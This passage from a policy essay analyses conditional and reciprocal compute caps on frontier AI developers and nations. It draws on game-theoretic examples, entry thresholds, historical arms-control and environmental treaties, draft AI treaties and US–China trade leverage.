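The reasoning is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. Critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, words the clause more briefly as "we may adjust our requirements".

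The requirement to stay above the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at level 10 and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards at level 4. OpenAI could go down to 5 but no lower, and a competitor with the same clause could not use OpenAI's 5 as a reason to go below 4. So two companies with this clause would not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. With many companies, though, the least careful one determines how far the others can lower theirs. OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, makes the final decision about whether the conditions hold.

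A compute cap could have a similar clause that lets a developer exceed the cap if a rival does, but by less than the rival did. The argument for releasing a developer from its commitment would be weaker for a compute cap than for safeguards, because a second company racing towards a dangerous system may add a lot of harm, while one more company offering help that people can already get may add little.

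### What executives have said they would do

Some heads of the largest developers have said they would slow down or pause AI development in general if others did, though they were not talking about a cap on each company's compute. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), collects several of these statements. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, had said in December that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.

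| | Limit | Condition | Judge | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A pause | Other countries and companies pause, and he knows it | None | None |
| Amodei | An attempt to slow down | Other countries slow down | None | None |
| Musk | Slower AI and robotics | That he could do it | None | None |

Hassabis's version is the most useful because "if he knew" at least requires proof. But it comes with no list of countries and companies, so if taken literally, it lets any small laboratory anywhere prevent the pause. No rival could meet Musk's condition, and Musk already controls one of the five largest users of AI compute.

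These statements are still useful because they suggest that the speakers see the obstacle to slowing down as rivalry, not a belief that it would be wrong. Others can also hold the speakers to what they said in public, as Sanders did by including statements from Hassabis and Amodei in the findings of a bill.

### American bills and other countries' laws

That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), links American limits to laws abroad, but differently from a reciprocal cap. Sanders introduced it in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a sponsor of the House version. It would bar anyone in the United States from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed certain safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium. The safeguards include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and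 rules to protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities.

This part of the bill is unilateral. The moratorium would start whatever China did, and it would not end if China refused to follow. The ban on upgrades would come close to freezing total computing capacity, but the moratorium would not limit each company separately, so a rich company could still grow by buying or renting a competitor's existing data centres.

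The condition about other countries applies to exports. The Commerce Department would have to block sales of AI computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to the American safeguards. The sponsors say this would stop a global race. It would deal with one weakness of a domestic limit, which is that chips American companies can't install become available to foreign buyers. But it would not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

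The condition would be hard to apply. It compares other countries' safeguards with ones that Congress has not yet passed, so the United States would at first fail its own test. Those safeguards also include union jobs, an end to subsidies for new data centres and a local right to reject them. On a strict reading, a country that controlled dangerous AI well could fail because it subsidised a data centre. The bill has no procedure for deciding what counts as comparable. A foreign country could also pass without a moratorium, because the test covers the safeguards and not the ban on construction.

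Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version, introduced in June, went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Two later proposals also combine domestic limits with action abroad. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes pauses at home, prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, and a national policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls. In the summary, the domestic ban does not depend on those agreements. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026)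 reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called in December for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China. None of these pauses depends on what China does.

So these proposals put pressure on other countries but offer them little in return. The American limit would not tighten if China accepted one of its own, or lapse if China refused. By contrast, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to a mutual deal on pacing.

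### A country that starts first and then adjusts

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed design for a country that does not want to wait. American developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. These minimums in effect set a 5% cap on compute for making models more capable, which includes training, experiments and the AI systems that help with research.

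The effect is severe. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company has 20 units of compute and spends 64% of it on making models more capable.

| | Before any limit | Per-entity cap of 8 units | The 70% and 25% minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Compute for making models more capable | 12.8 | 8 at most | 1 at most |

The AI Futures Project expects some of the published safety work to also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of compute would, so the last figure is effectively closer to 2. That still cuts research much more than the cap of 8 would, but the company keeps all its chips and most of its revenue.

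The limit is a share of the company's own compute, however, so it grows when the company buys more chips. If this company tripled its compute every year, its 5% limit would return to 12.8 units in about two years and four months. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the models' capabilities and adjust the percentages as it learns more.

A company could try to evade the minimums by paying an outside customer to generate training data with its model and send the results back. The proposal would bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its compute.

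Publication addresses a different problem, which is that nobody can reliably separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. If a company used its safety share to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results free. This works well among American companies, but when only one country has the rule, its foreign rivals can read the results too. The AI Futures Project recognises this and thinks that publishing *all* AI research makes more sense under an international agreement than for the United States alone.

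The proposal would adjust to China's actions through another part of the design, a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps averaging 1% a month. That is a very high risk, since three companies each running it would reach a combined risk of about 40% in 17 months. The government would first set the maximum at a level the United States could achieve without Chinese help. The United States could then respond in kind if China introduced similar regulation, or relax its limit if China accelerated.

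The same rule could apply to the compute shares. If China accelerated, Washington could let developers use 10% of their compute for capability research instead of 5%, which would double the compute for that research without adding chips. If China accepted a limit, the share could fall to 3%. This would give China a much more direct reason to regulate than the moratorium bill does.

Tightening in response to Chinese restraint is more attractive for the United States than relaxing in response to Chinese acceleration. Tightening makes both countries safer, while relaxing means accepting more risk of a disaster at home just as the risk from China is rising. If a second racer adds a great deal of danger, Washington might be better off not carrying out its threat to relax, and Beijing may realise this. The proposal also does not define "similar regulation" or how fast China would have to move to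 count as accelerating.

### When everyone waits

Suppose developer A will cap its compute only if developer B does, and B will cap only if A does. Both keep their word if they both cap, but also if neither does, so promises of this kind can go on indefinitely without anyone slowing down.

The simplest remedy is to make the commitment depend on the rival's signature instead of its conduct. A signs an agreement that takes effect 30 days after B signs it, so B can sign without having to cap first. With many parties, the agreement also has to set the number of signatures needed for it to take effect.

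This helps only if the two sides want the agreement, and a promise by itself is weak evidence that they do. In the assurance game, A does better when B caps, whether A caps (3 instead of −2) or races (2 instead of −1). So A has a reason to promise restraint even if it intends to break the promise, and B has a reason to doubt what A says. A sincere promise can also involve little sacrifice, as when an executive offers to pause if every other company and country does, but thinks the chance of that is 1%.

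One reply is to start with a small cut that still involves some sacrifice. Instead of going from 20 units to 8 at once, A could cut 2 units, wait for B to make an agreed cut, and then cut 2 more, reaching 8 after six rounds. If each round brings a sixth of the sacrifice and a sixth of the safety benefit, A needs as much confidence in B to justify the first round as to justify the whole cap. But it risks only a sixth as much, and it sees how B behaves before the next round.

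The AI Futures Project describes a similar process among companies. If they all trusted the same risk assessments, they could lower their risk step by step, each responding to the others. It warns that this would be very fragile, because one company that broke away could send all the others back to racing. Its proposed trial, in which companies set aside 5–20% of their compute for published safety research, would be a less ambitious start. A company can probably sustain that even if some rivals do not follow, though the trial would do little to slow anyone down.

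### When one side says the other cheated

A release clause makes a cap easier to accept, because no one has to stay under it while a rival breaks it. It also gives anyone who wants to leave a reason to accuse the other side. Honest mistakes can also end the agreement. Suppose each side has a 2% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and any such conclusion ends the agreement. Then there is about a 77% chance that a false alarm ends it within three years.

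A named judge reduces this risk. If two independent judges had to agree before release, and each was wrong 2% of the time, the chance of a false release over three years would fall to about 3%. Requiring both to agree would also slow detection. If each judge had an 80% chance of noticing a real violation in a given month, the chance that both would notice it that month would be only 64%. The AI Futures Project's design for American companies would instead average the estimates of several assessors, with the same weights for every company, so that no single assessor could decide the result. The project expects agreeing on auditors to be much harder for the United States and China than for a single government.

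How far the limit loosens also matters. Under the AI Futures Project's compute shares, a developer that raised capability research from 5% of its compute back to 64% would almost immediately have nearly 13 times as much compute for that research. The AI Futures Project calls compute that an international agreement has kept from such research "dry tinder", because AI could advance very fast once the agreement ended. A government that expected its rival to use a release clause would therefore have a strong reason to use its own first.

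Releasing A from only part of its commitment would be safer. If B exceeded the cap by 1 unit, A could exceed it by up to 1 unit until B came back under it. A would gain very little from a knowingly false accusation, and a mistaken one would be easy to reverse. But a small response may come too late if B cheats on a large scale for months before anyone notices.

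## Caps that take effect once enough actors join

When each developer will cap its compute only if the others do, they can sign an agreement that binds nobody until enough of them have signed. The entry threshold, the point at which the cap takes effect, can be a number of signers or the share of compute they hold. Signing early carries little risk because a signer isn't bound until enough others join. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties have such a threshold.

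### Assurance contracts

Economists call this arrangement an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates it with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The dike is useless unless it is six feet high. If everyone helps, each person gains 900. Someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950, and someone who works while the others stay at home loses 100. People may therefore stay at home because they fear their work will be wasted, or because they hope to benefit from other people's work.

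The mayor can remove the fear by promising that work will start only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. Nobody can then lose 100, but staying at home while others build still leaves a person 50 better off than helping. If the mayor promises to start only if *everyone* signs up to help, nobody can free-ride, because anyone who refuses gets no dike. Everyone signing is now an equilibrium, but so is nobody signing. A person who expects a neighbour to refuse gains nothing by signing, so they won't sign if it takes even a little effort, and this pessimism becomes self-fulfilling.

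Signing publicly could alarm an AI company's investors or attract an antitrust lawsuit like *Buist*. Some online pledge platforms keep names secret until enough people have signed. Such secrecy might protect a company from its investors, but a secret pact among competitors would look even worse in court than a public one.

Tabarrok's solution is to pay the signers if the contract fails. Suppose each signer gets 10 if too few others sign. Someone who expects the contract to fail will sign to collect the 10, and someone who expects it to succeed will sign to get the dike. If the contract needs everyone's signature, signing is the best choice whatever the others do, so in theory the promoter never has to pay.

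A government or foundation could make a similar offer to AI developers, but it works only if the signers would benefit from the cap. In Tabarrok's model, people who would lose from a successful contract sign until they are one short of the threshold, and then collect the payment. Developers that think AI is fairly safe might do the same. The contract is also less reliable when the promoter does not know how much each person values the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples of this, it succeeds only about half the time. For the United States or China, it is hard to imagine who could pay either country enough to change its decision.

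### Five developers and a threshold

Suppose five developers hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the compute used at the frontier, which is close to Epoch AI's estimates for the five frontier developers. A developer loses 1 unit by capping its compute. Every developer, capped or not, gains 2 units times the share of compute under the cap, because development becomes safer.

No developer caps alone, because even the largest would gain only 0.6 and give up 1. If all five cap, each gains 2 and gives up 1.

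With a 75% threshold, the three largest developers can start the cap by themselves. Each gains 1.5 and gives up 1. As long as the two smallest stay out, the cap needs all three, so any that refused would get nothing, which gives each a reason to sign. The two smallest then gain 1.5 each without giving anything up. The table shows the net results for several thresholds, assuming that the largest developers join first.

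| Entry threshold | Who caps | Net gain of each capped developer | Gain of each uncapped developer | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | The two largest | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 75% | The three largest | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | The four largest | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 100% | All five | 1 | None left | 5 |

A higher threshold leaves fewer free riders but gives more developers a veto. At 75%, only the largest developer can block the cap alone, because the other four hold 70%. At 100%, any of the five can block it. The smallest could then refuse to sign until the other four gave it a large part of their combined gain of 4.

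In this example, the smallest developer's cap adds 0.2 to everyone's gain, for a total of 1, which equals what that developer loses by accepting it. A 90% threshold therefore produces the same total net gain as a 100% threshold, and it prevents the smallest developer from blocking the caps by refusing to join.

The developers would probably disagree about where to set the threshold. With a 75% threshold, each of the three largest gets 0.5. With a 100% threshold, each gets 1, but only if the two smallest also sign. The three largest should therefore insist on unanimity if they think the chance of both signing is above 50%. Unanimity is better for the group as a whole only if that chance is above 90%, because the total rises only from 4.5 to 5. The two smallest prefer the 75% threshold because they get more without capping their own compute.

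A threshold also doesn't determine which developers free-ride. At 75%, all the developers except the third-largest hold 80% between them and could start the cap without it. The third-largest would then gain 1.6 without joining, so it has a reason to wait and see whether the two smallest will sign, and they have the same reason to wait for it. A deadline for signing would help, since a developer that waited too long would lose the cap altogether.

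### Staying in once the cap has started

Suppose the three largest developers have started the cap, and the third-largest then leaves. The remaining two still cover 55% of compute and gain 0.1 each, so they might keep the cap. If they do, the developer that left gets 1.1 instead of 0.5. It therefore benefits from leaving, even though it earlier benefited from joining because the cap could not start without it.

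The agreement could prevent this by applying the threshold continuously, so that the cap lapses whenever members hold less than 75%. The third-largest developer would then gain nothing by leaving. A treaty would need an explicit clause to do this. By default, under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force.

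Such a clause works only if the members would let the cap lapse. If the third-largest left, the two largest would rather keep the cap and gain 0.1 than end it and gain nothing, so they could agree to continue. The third-largest knows this, so the clause may not deter it from leaving.

The economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties is largely about this problem. His *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues that a treaty must be "self-enforcing" because no third party can make states join or comply. Members must prefer staying to leaving and must want to carry out any punishment they threaten. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) analyses two models of such treaties, one of which rules out punishments that the members would later agree to cancel. Both models suggest that these treaties can often achieve little. *A Theory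 of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, the limit ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

In the five-developer example, the two largest can sustain a cap without a special clause. If either left, the other would lose by keeping the cap alone and would certainly drop it, so the one that left would get nothing. But a cap on these two covers only 55% of compute and produces 3.5 of the possible 5.

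There are few frontier developers compared with the nearly 200 countries in a climate treaty. Barrett also thinks countries cooperate more easily when they deal with each other often, because each can respond to what the others do. Developers that release new models every few weeks meet that condition better than most governments do.

### Counting members or counting compute

The simplest threshold is a number of signatures. If any three were enough in the example, the three smallest developers could start a cap that covered 45% of compute. Each would gain 0.9 and lose 1, while the two largest kept racing. This could easily happen in practice, because a small developer that is still below the cap gives up nothing by signing.

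A threshold based on compute avoids this, but the signers have to agree on how to measure compute. Epoch AI estimates that the three largest of the five developers hold about 74% of the group's compute. These estimates may be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, so it would be unclear whether those three met a 75% threshold. The agreement also has to specify what the percentage is a share of. The five developers together used only about 38% of all the AI compute in operation, so they could not meet a threshold of 75% of world compute even if all of them signed.

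If a cap on countries takes effect once its signatories hold a set share of the world's AI compute, it can easily leave out the rival it was meant to include. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China has about 10%. With a 70% threshold, the cap could start as soon as the United States signed, which would effectively make it unilateral. Only a threshold above roughly 90% would require China to join, and it would also let other countries block the cap if together they held a tenth of the compute. Even then, China might hold too little compute to be needed, because nobody knows exactly how many smuggled chips it has. It would be simpler to name both countries in the agreement.

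The shares of compute also change after the cap starts. Suppose members hold 75% of the compute and stop adding more, while outsiders triple theirs every year. The members' share falls to 50% after one year and 25% after two. In the example, a cap is not worthwhile once it covers less than half of the compute. An agreement with a fixed cap therefore has to bring in the outsiders fairly quickly or keep chips away from them.

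### What happened to earlier treaties

Four treaties show how different thresholds have worked. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement limit greenhouse gases, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would ban all nuclear explosions.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), Article 16 | At least 11 ratifications, from members with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 | In force on the planned date, 1 January 1989 |
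| CTBT (1996), Article XIV | Ratification by all 44 states on a list, then 180 days | Not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997), Article 25 | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | In force in February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement (2015), Article 21 | 55 ratifications, from countries with an estimated 55% of world emissions, then 30 days | In force on 4 November 2016 |

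The Montreal Protocol's threshold counted both members and their share of consumption, and it used consumption from a past year so that nobody could change the shares by producing more. Every country eventually joined, but the threshold was only part of the reason. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed out, and *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy and social norms, partly credits the threat of trade restrictions. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to take part.

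The Paris Agreement took effect in less than eleven months. China and the United States, which together produced about 38% of world emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016. But joining required little, since each country sets its own target. Barrett points out in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that the agreement would not stop India from doubling its coal consumption within a decade, as it planned. Barrett considers enforcement the biggest challenge for such agreements, partly because a country may be unwilling to cut its emissions without assurance that others will do the same. A threshold can assure a country that enough others have joined, but not that they will do much.

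Kyoto's threshold gave Russia a veto that the negotiators had not planned. The United States, which had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' emissions, refused to join in 2001. After that, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had produced about 17%. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. Many observers thought Russia had ratified in return for that deal.

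The CTBT can take effect only when all 44 states on its list have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. The list covers states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Nearly 180 countries have ratified the treaty, but at the end of 2023 nine of the 44 were not among them, including the United States, China and Russia, which had revoked its ratification that year. The list had a good reason behind it, because a test ban that left out a country able to build nuclear weapons would have been worth much less to that country's rivals, but it gave too many states a veto.

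A cap that named only the United States and China would need only those two countries to ratify it before it took effect. Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have built a network of about 300 monitoring stations while they wait for the treaty to take effect. Governments could likewise begin counting each other's chips before anyone had to give any up.

### Two draft treaties for AI

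Two published drafts show how these choices might look in an AI treaty. Miotti (2023) wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both would limit the number of operations used to train a single AI system, and neither would impose a per-entity cap, despite the first draft's title.

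| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most operations for training one system | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Existing systems above the limit | Banned | Allowed, with at most 10²³ operations of further training |
| Entry into force | 60 days after the second ratification | No article sets a threshold, but the United States and China lead from the start |
| Notice before leaving | 6 months | 12 months |

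Under Miotti's draft, any two countries could bring the treaty into force, however little compute they had. If the United States and Britain ratified it, both would have to obey the limit while China remained free to exceed it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a similar approach, in which the United States and Britain would adopt national compute caps immediately and the first to do so would draft a treaty. Miotti and Wasil expected most of the major AI powers to sign within 12 months of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, but no such treaty was signed in that time.

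An entry threshold of two gives almost no assurance unless the treaty specifies which two governments must ratify. A cautious government could wait to ratify until its rivals have, but then every government might wait for the others, which is the problem an entry threshold is supposed to solve.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China through an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Each country could also veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two could therefore start the agreement by themselves but would soon need nearly everyone else to join. The paper describes one possible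 path in which the two governments begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information, and adopt binding limits only after testing ways to verify those limits.

A limit on each training run has very different effects from a cap on each developer. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 10,000 seconds. A developer with 1.5 million could therefore reach the limit in about 11 minutes and then start another run. To address this, the draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10²² operations, restrict those runs to approved techniques, and require members to ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

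A per-entity cap of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would allow a 90-day run of about 10²⁸ operations, more than 10,000 times the drafts' limit. Such a cap would give very little protection to people who think a single large run could be catastrophic. But the drafts' limit does too little for people who worry about one company's power, because a company could own any number of chips and use them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues come closest to limiting ownership by letting the Executive Council restrict how many AI chips the world makes each year.

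The same administrative system could support either kind of limit. Scher and colleagues propose requiring members to keep a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update it at least every 90 days. If the register also recorded which company owned or used each cluster, members could use it to enforce a per-entity cap.

### Leaving the agreement

Both drafts let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording comes from nuclear treaties, and in practice the country that wants to leave judges whether the condition is met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how countries have used such clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because the treaty prohibited defences it wanted against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced in 2003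 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and others still do not accept the withdrawal as valid.

Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not necessarily keep countries in the treaty. They could still break it, and a government that can't leave legally may refuse to join. Finke expects governments to want a way out because their views on the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly.

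The notice period for withdrawal depends on which rival the members worry about most. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly get enough chips to catch up, and wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke therefore bases the notice period on how fast someone can build a frontier data centre. The fastest so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

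Scher and colleagues worry more about countries that leave. During its 12 months' notice, a departing country would have to move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council controls, or make them permanently unusable. Otherwise, a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help, and then leave to race to develop AI.

It is hard to believe that the United States would comply with this rule and give up nearly all of its AI compute because it had left a treaty. The rule might restrain a small country, but against a great power it would amount to a threat of force. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea and suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

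An agreement can also end on a fixed date. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

If a limit on training runs expired on a fixed date, developers could stockpile chips for five years and start an enormous run that day. A per-entity cap on chips would prevent this, because developers would have to wait until the cap ended to buy the chips and build the data centres. That would give everyone else more time to respond.

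### How members would treat outsiders

Members can make free-riding less attractive by penalising countries or developers that stay out. In the five-developer example, suppose the three largest have capped. The fourth gets 1.5 by staying out and 0.8 by joining, so it joins if the penalty is more than 0.7. The fifth then gets 1.8 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it joins if the penalty is more than 0.8. A penalty of 0.9 would bring both in.

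Barrett explains that penalties of this kind make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others have. Someone still has to start the agreement, though, because a small group's refusal to trade does outsiders little harm. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly concludes that linking trade to a shared goal creates a coordination game "at best". An entry threshold and a trade penalty therefore work well together, because the threshold makes it safe for the first members to join and the penalty gives the rest a reason to follow. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a gentler version for climate change, in which members give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

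Miotti's draft has no trade penalties for countries that stay out, while Scher and colleagues' draft has severe ones. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. They could normally sell AI chips to each other. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would monitor its use, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban these rentals too.

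If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such attacks as acts of aggression.

An outsider would have made no such promise, and might retaliate. The draft bases these attacks on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training an AI system is one. The threat would also be much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons.

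A chip embargo would be least effective against China, which makes some of its own chips and already can't buy most of the best American ones. If China were a member, an embargo could put heavy pressure on almost any other country, provided the main suppliers took part. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of advanced memory. The embargo would fail without Taiwan and the Netherlands, though they might count for little under a threshold based on who holds compute. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following its practice on nuclear energy, where it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

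## Equal or unequal limits: what terms a trailing country would accept

An embargo probably could not force China to accept a cap, so China would have to find the terms acceptable. The obvious offer is the same cap for everyone, but that can mean several things, and a leading country and a trailing one are unlikely to agree on which is fair.

### Four kinds of equal cap

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of compute, split among five developers with 20 each, and the follower has 10 units, split between two developers with 5 each. An equal cap could be a ceiling for each developer (say 10 units), a ceiling for each country (say 50), an equal percentage cut (say 50%), or a freeze at present levels. Every version except the freeze would reduce the leader's compute by 50 units, provided nobody else in the country takes up the surplus.

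| Rule | Leader | Follower at first | Most the follower may reach | Leader's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units per developer | 50 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50 units per country | 50 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 50% cut | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 to 1 |

The follower does best under the national ceiling, which takes nothing from it and lets it catch up with the leader. The leader does best under the freeze. The percentage cut is the worst of the four for the follower, even though it sounds even-handed, because the follower loses half of its small stock and can never catch up.

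The result for the per-developer ceiling assumes that neither country adds developers. If the follower set up eight more developers with 10 units each, it would have 100 units, twice as many as the leader. The leader could add developers too, so the ceiling would not limit either country's total. It would favour whichever government could make separate developers work as one.

The leader might therefore insist on counting all the laboratories under one government's direction as a single entity, which would hold the follower to 10 units against the leader's 50. The definition of an entity alone can thus change the outcome from a 5 to 1 advantage for the leader to a 2 to 1 advantage for the follower. Adding a national ceiling would make the definition matter much less. With limits of 10 per developer and 50 per country, the follower could add three developers before reaching the national limit.

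A freeze or a percentage cut also needs a starting figure, which would be awkward for China. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips. Declaring those chips would mean admitting to having them and might expose China's suppliers, while leaving them out would lower its limit by about a third.

### What Japan accepted in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known case of a country agreeing to a lower limit than its rivals. It limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five powers, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that everyone stop building and scrap many ships, and based the ratio on the fleets the countries already had or were building.

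Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60% because its planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, slightly below that threshold, and 1.67 times the size at 60%, which was above it.

Japan accepted 60% anyway. The navy was taking nearly a third of the government's spending, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, believed that Japan would lose an unlimited building race against the United States. The treaty limited the American fleet as well. In return, the United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam, which made it much harder for them to fight near Japan. Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed,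 because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio, which they saw as a judgement that Japan was a lesser power. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan close to 70% in smaller warships overall but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through. The threat behind the bargain had also weakened, because Congress had for years left the American fleet smaller than the treaties allowed. In 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the equal ceiling per country from the table. The United States and Britain refused, Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in December 1936.

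Leaving did not improve Japan's position for long. In 1940 Congress authorised an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not hope to match, so Katō had been right about an unlimited race. Japan's experience suggests a trailing country can accept an inferior limit if it expects to do worse without one and gets something it values in return. But it may later reject the same limit, even against its own interest, if it comes to see the limit as a permanent mark of lower rank.

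The treaty still lasted almost fifteen years, which would be a very long time for a cap on AI. Its ratio was also far more favorable to the weaker side than a freeze on compute would be. If the leader stayed at 100 units of compute, a 5:3 ratio would let the follower grow from 10 to 60, while a freeze would keep it at 10.

### Threatening trade to get a deal

Goldstein and Salib argue in an October 2026 article that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. They wrote the article after Altman and Musk had joined Amodei's call for slower development, and it addresses pacing rather than a cap on each developer.

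The argument combines a concession with a threat, and the assurance game shows that fairer terms reduce the size of the threat needed. Suppose the United States caps, and China thinks a disaster unlikely enough that its expected loss from one is only 0.8. China then gets 3.2 by racing and 3 by capping, so it races. A trade penalty of more than 0.2 would change its choice. If the deal left China in second place and was therefore worth only 2 to it, the penalty would have to be more than 1.2.

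This is a tougher position than the one Goldstein and Salib took in March 2025, when they argued that rough parity already gave both countries a reason to cooperate. The game partly supports the change. Parity may make restraint attractive to a country that fears a disaster, but a country that thinks the danger is small needs another reason to hold back.

But China can also restrict trade. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, describes an unwritten bargain behind the US-China trade truce: Washington holds off on new technology controls, and China keeps exporting critical minerals. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November 2026, so it could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. An American threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would tolerate such retaliation for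 as long as necessary.

Another objection is that AI safety talks should be kept separate from trade. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants them "insulated" from the rest of the economic contest and says that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China. A trade threat would make that suspicion look justified.

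Thorbecke's advice makes sense for talks in which each side explains what it fears and what it is doing about it, since such talks require little sacrifice and some goodwill. It is less convincing for a binding cap, which would require a large sacrifice from China. China would probably want concessions on trade or chips in return, whatever Washington preferred. The Montreal Protocol also suggests that trade threats need not ruin an agreement. But a threat aimed only at China would be quite different from the protocol's ban on trade with every outsider, which was softened by payments to poorer members.

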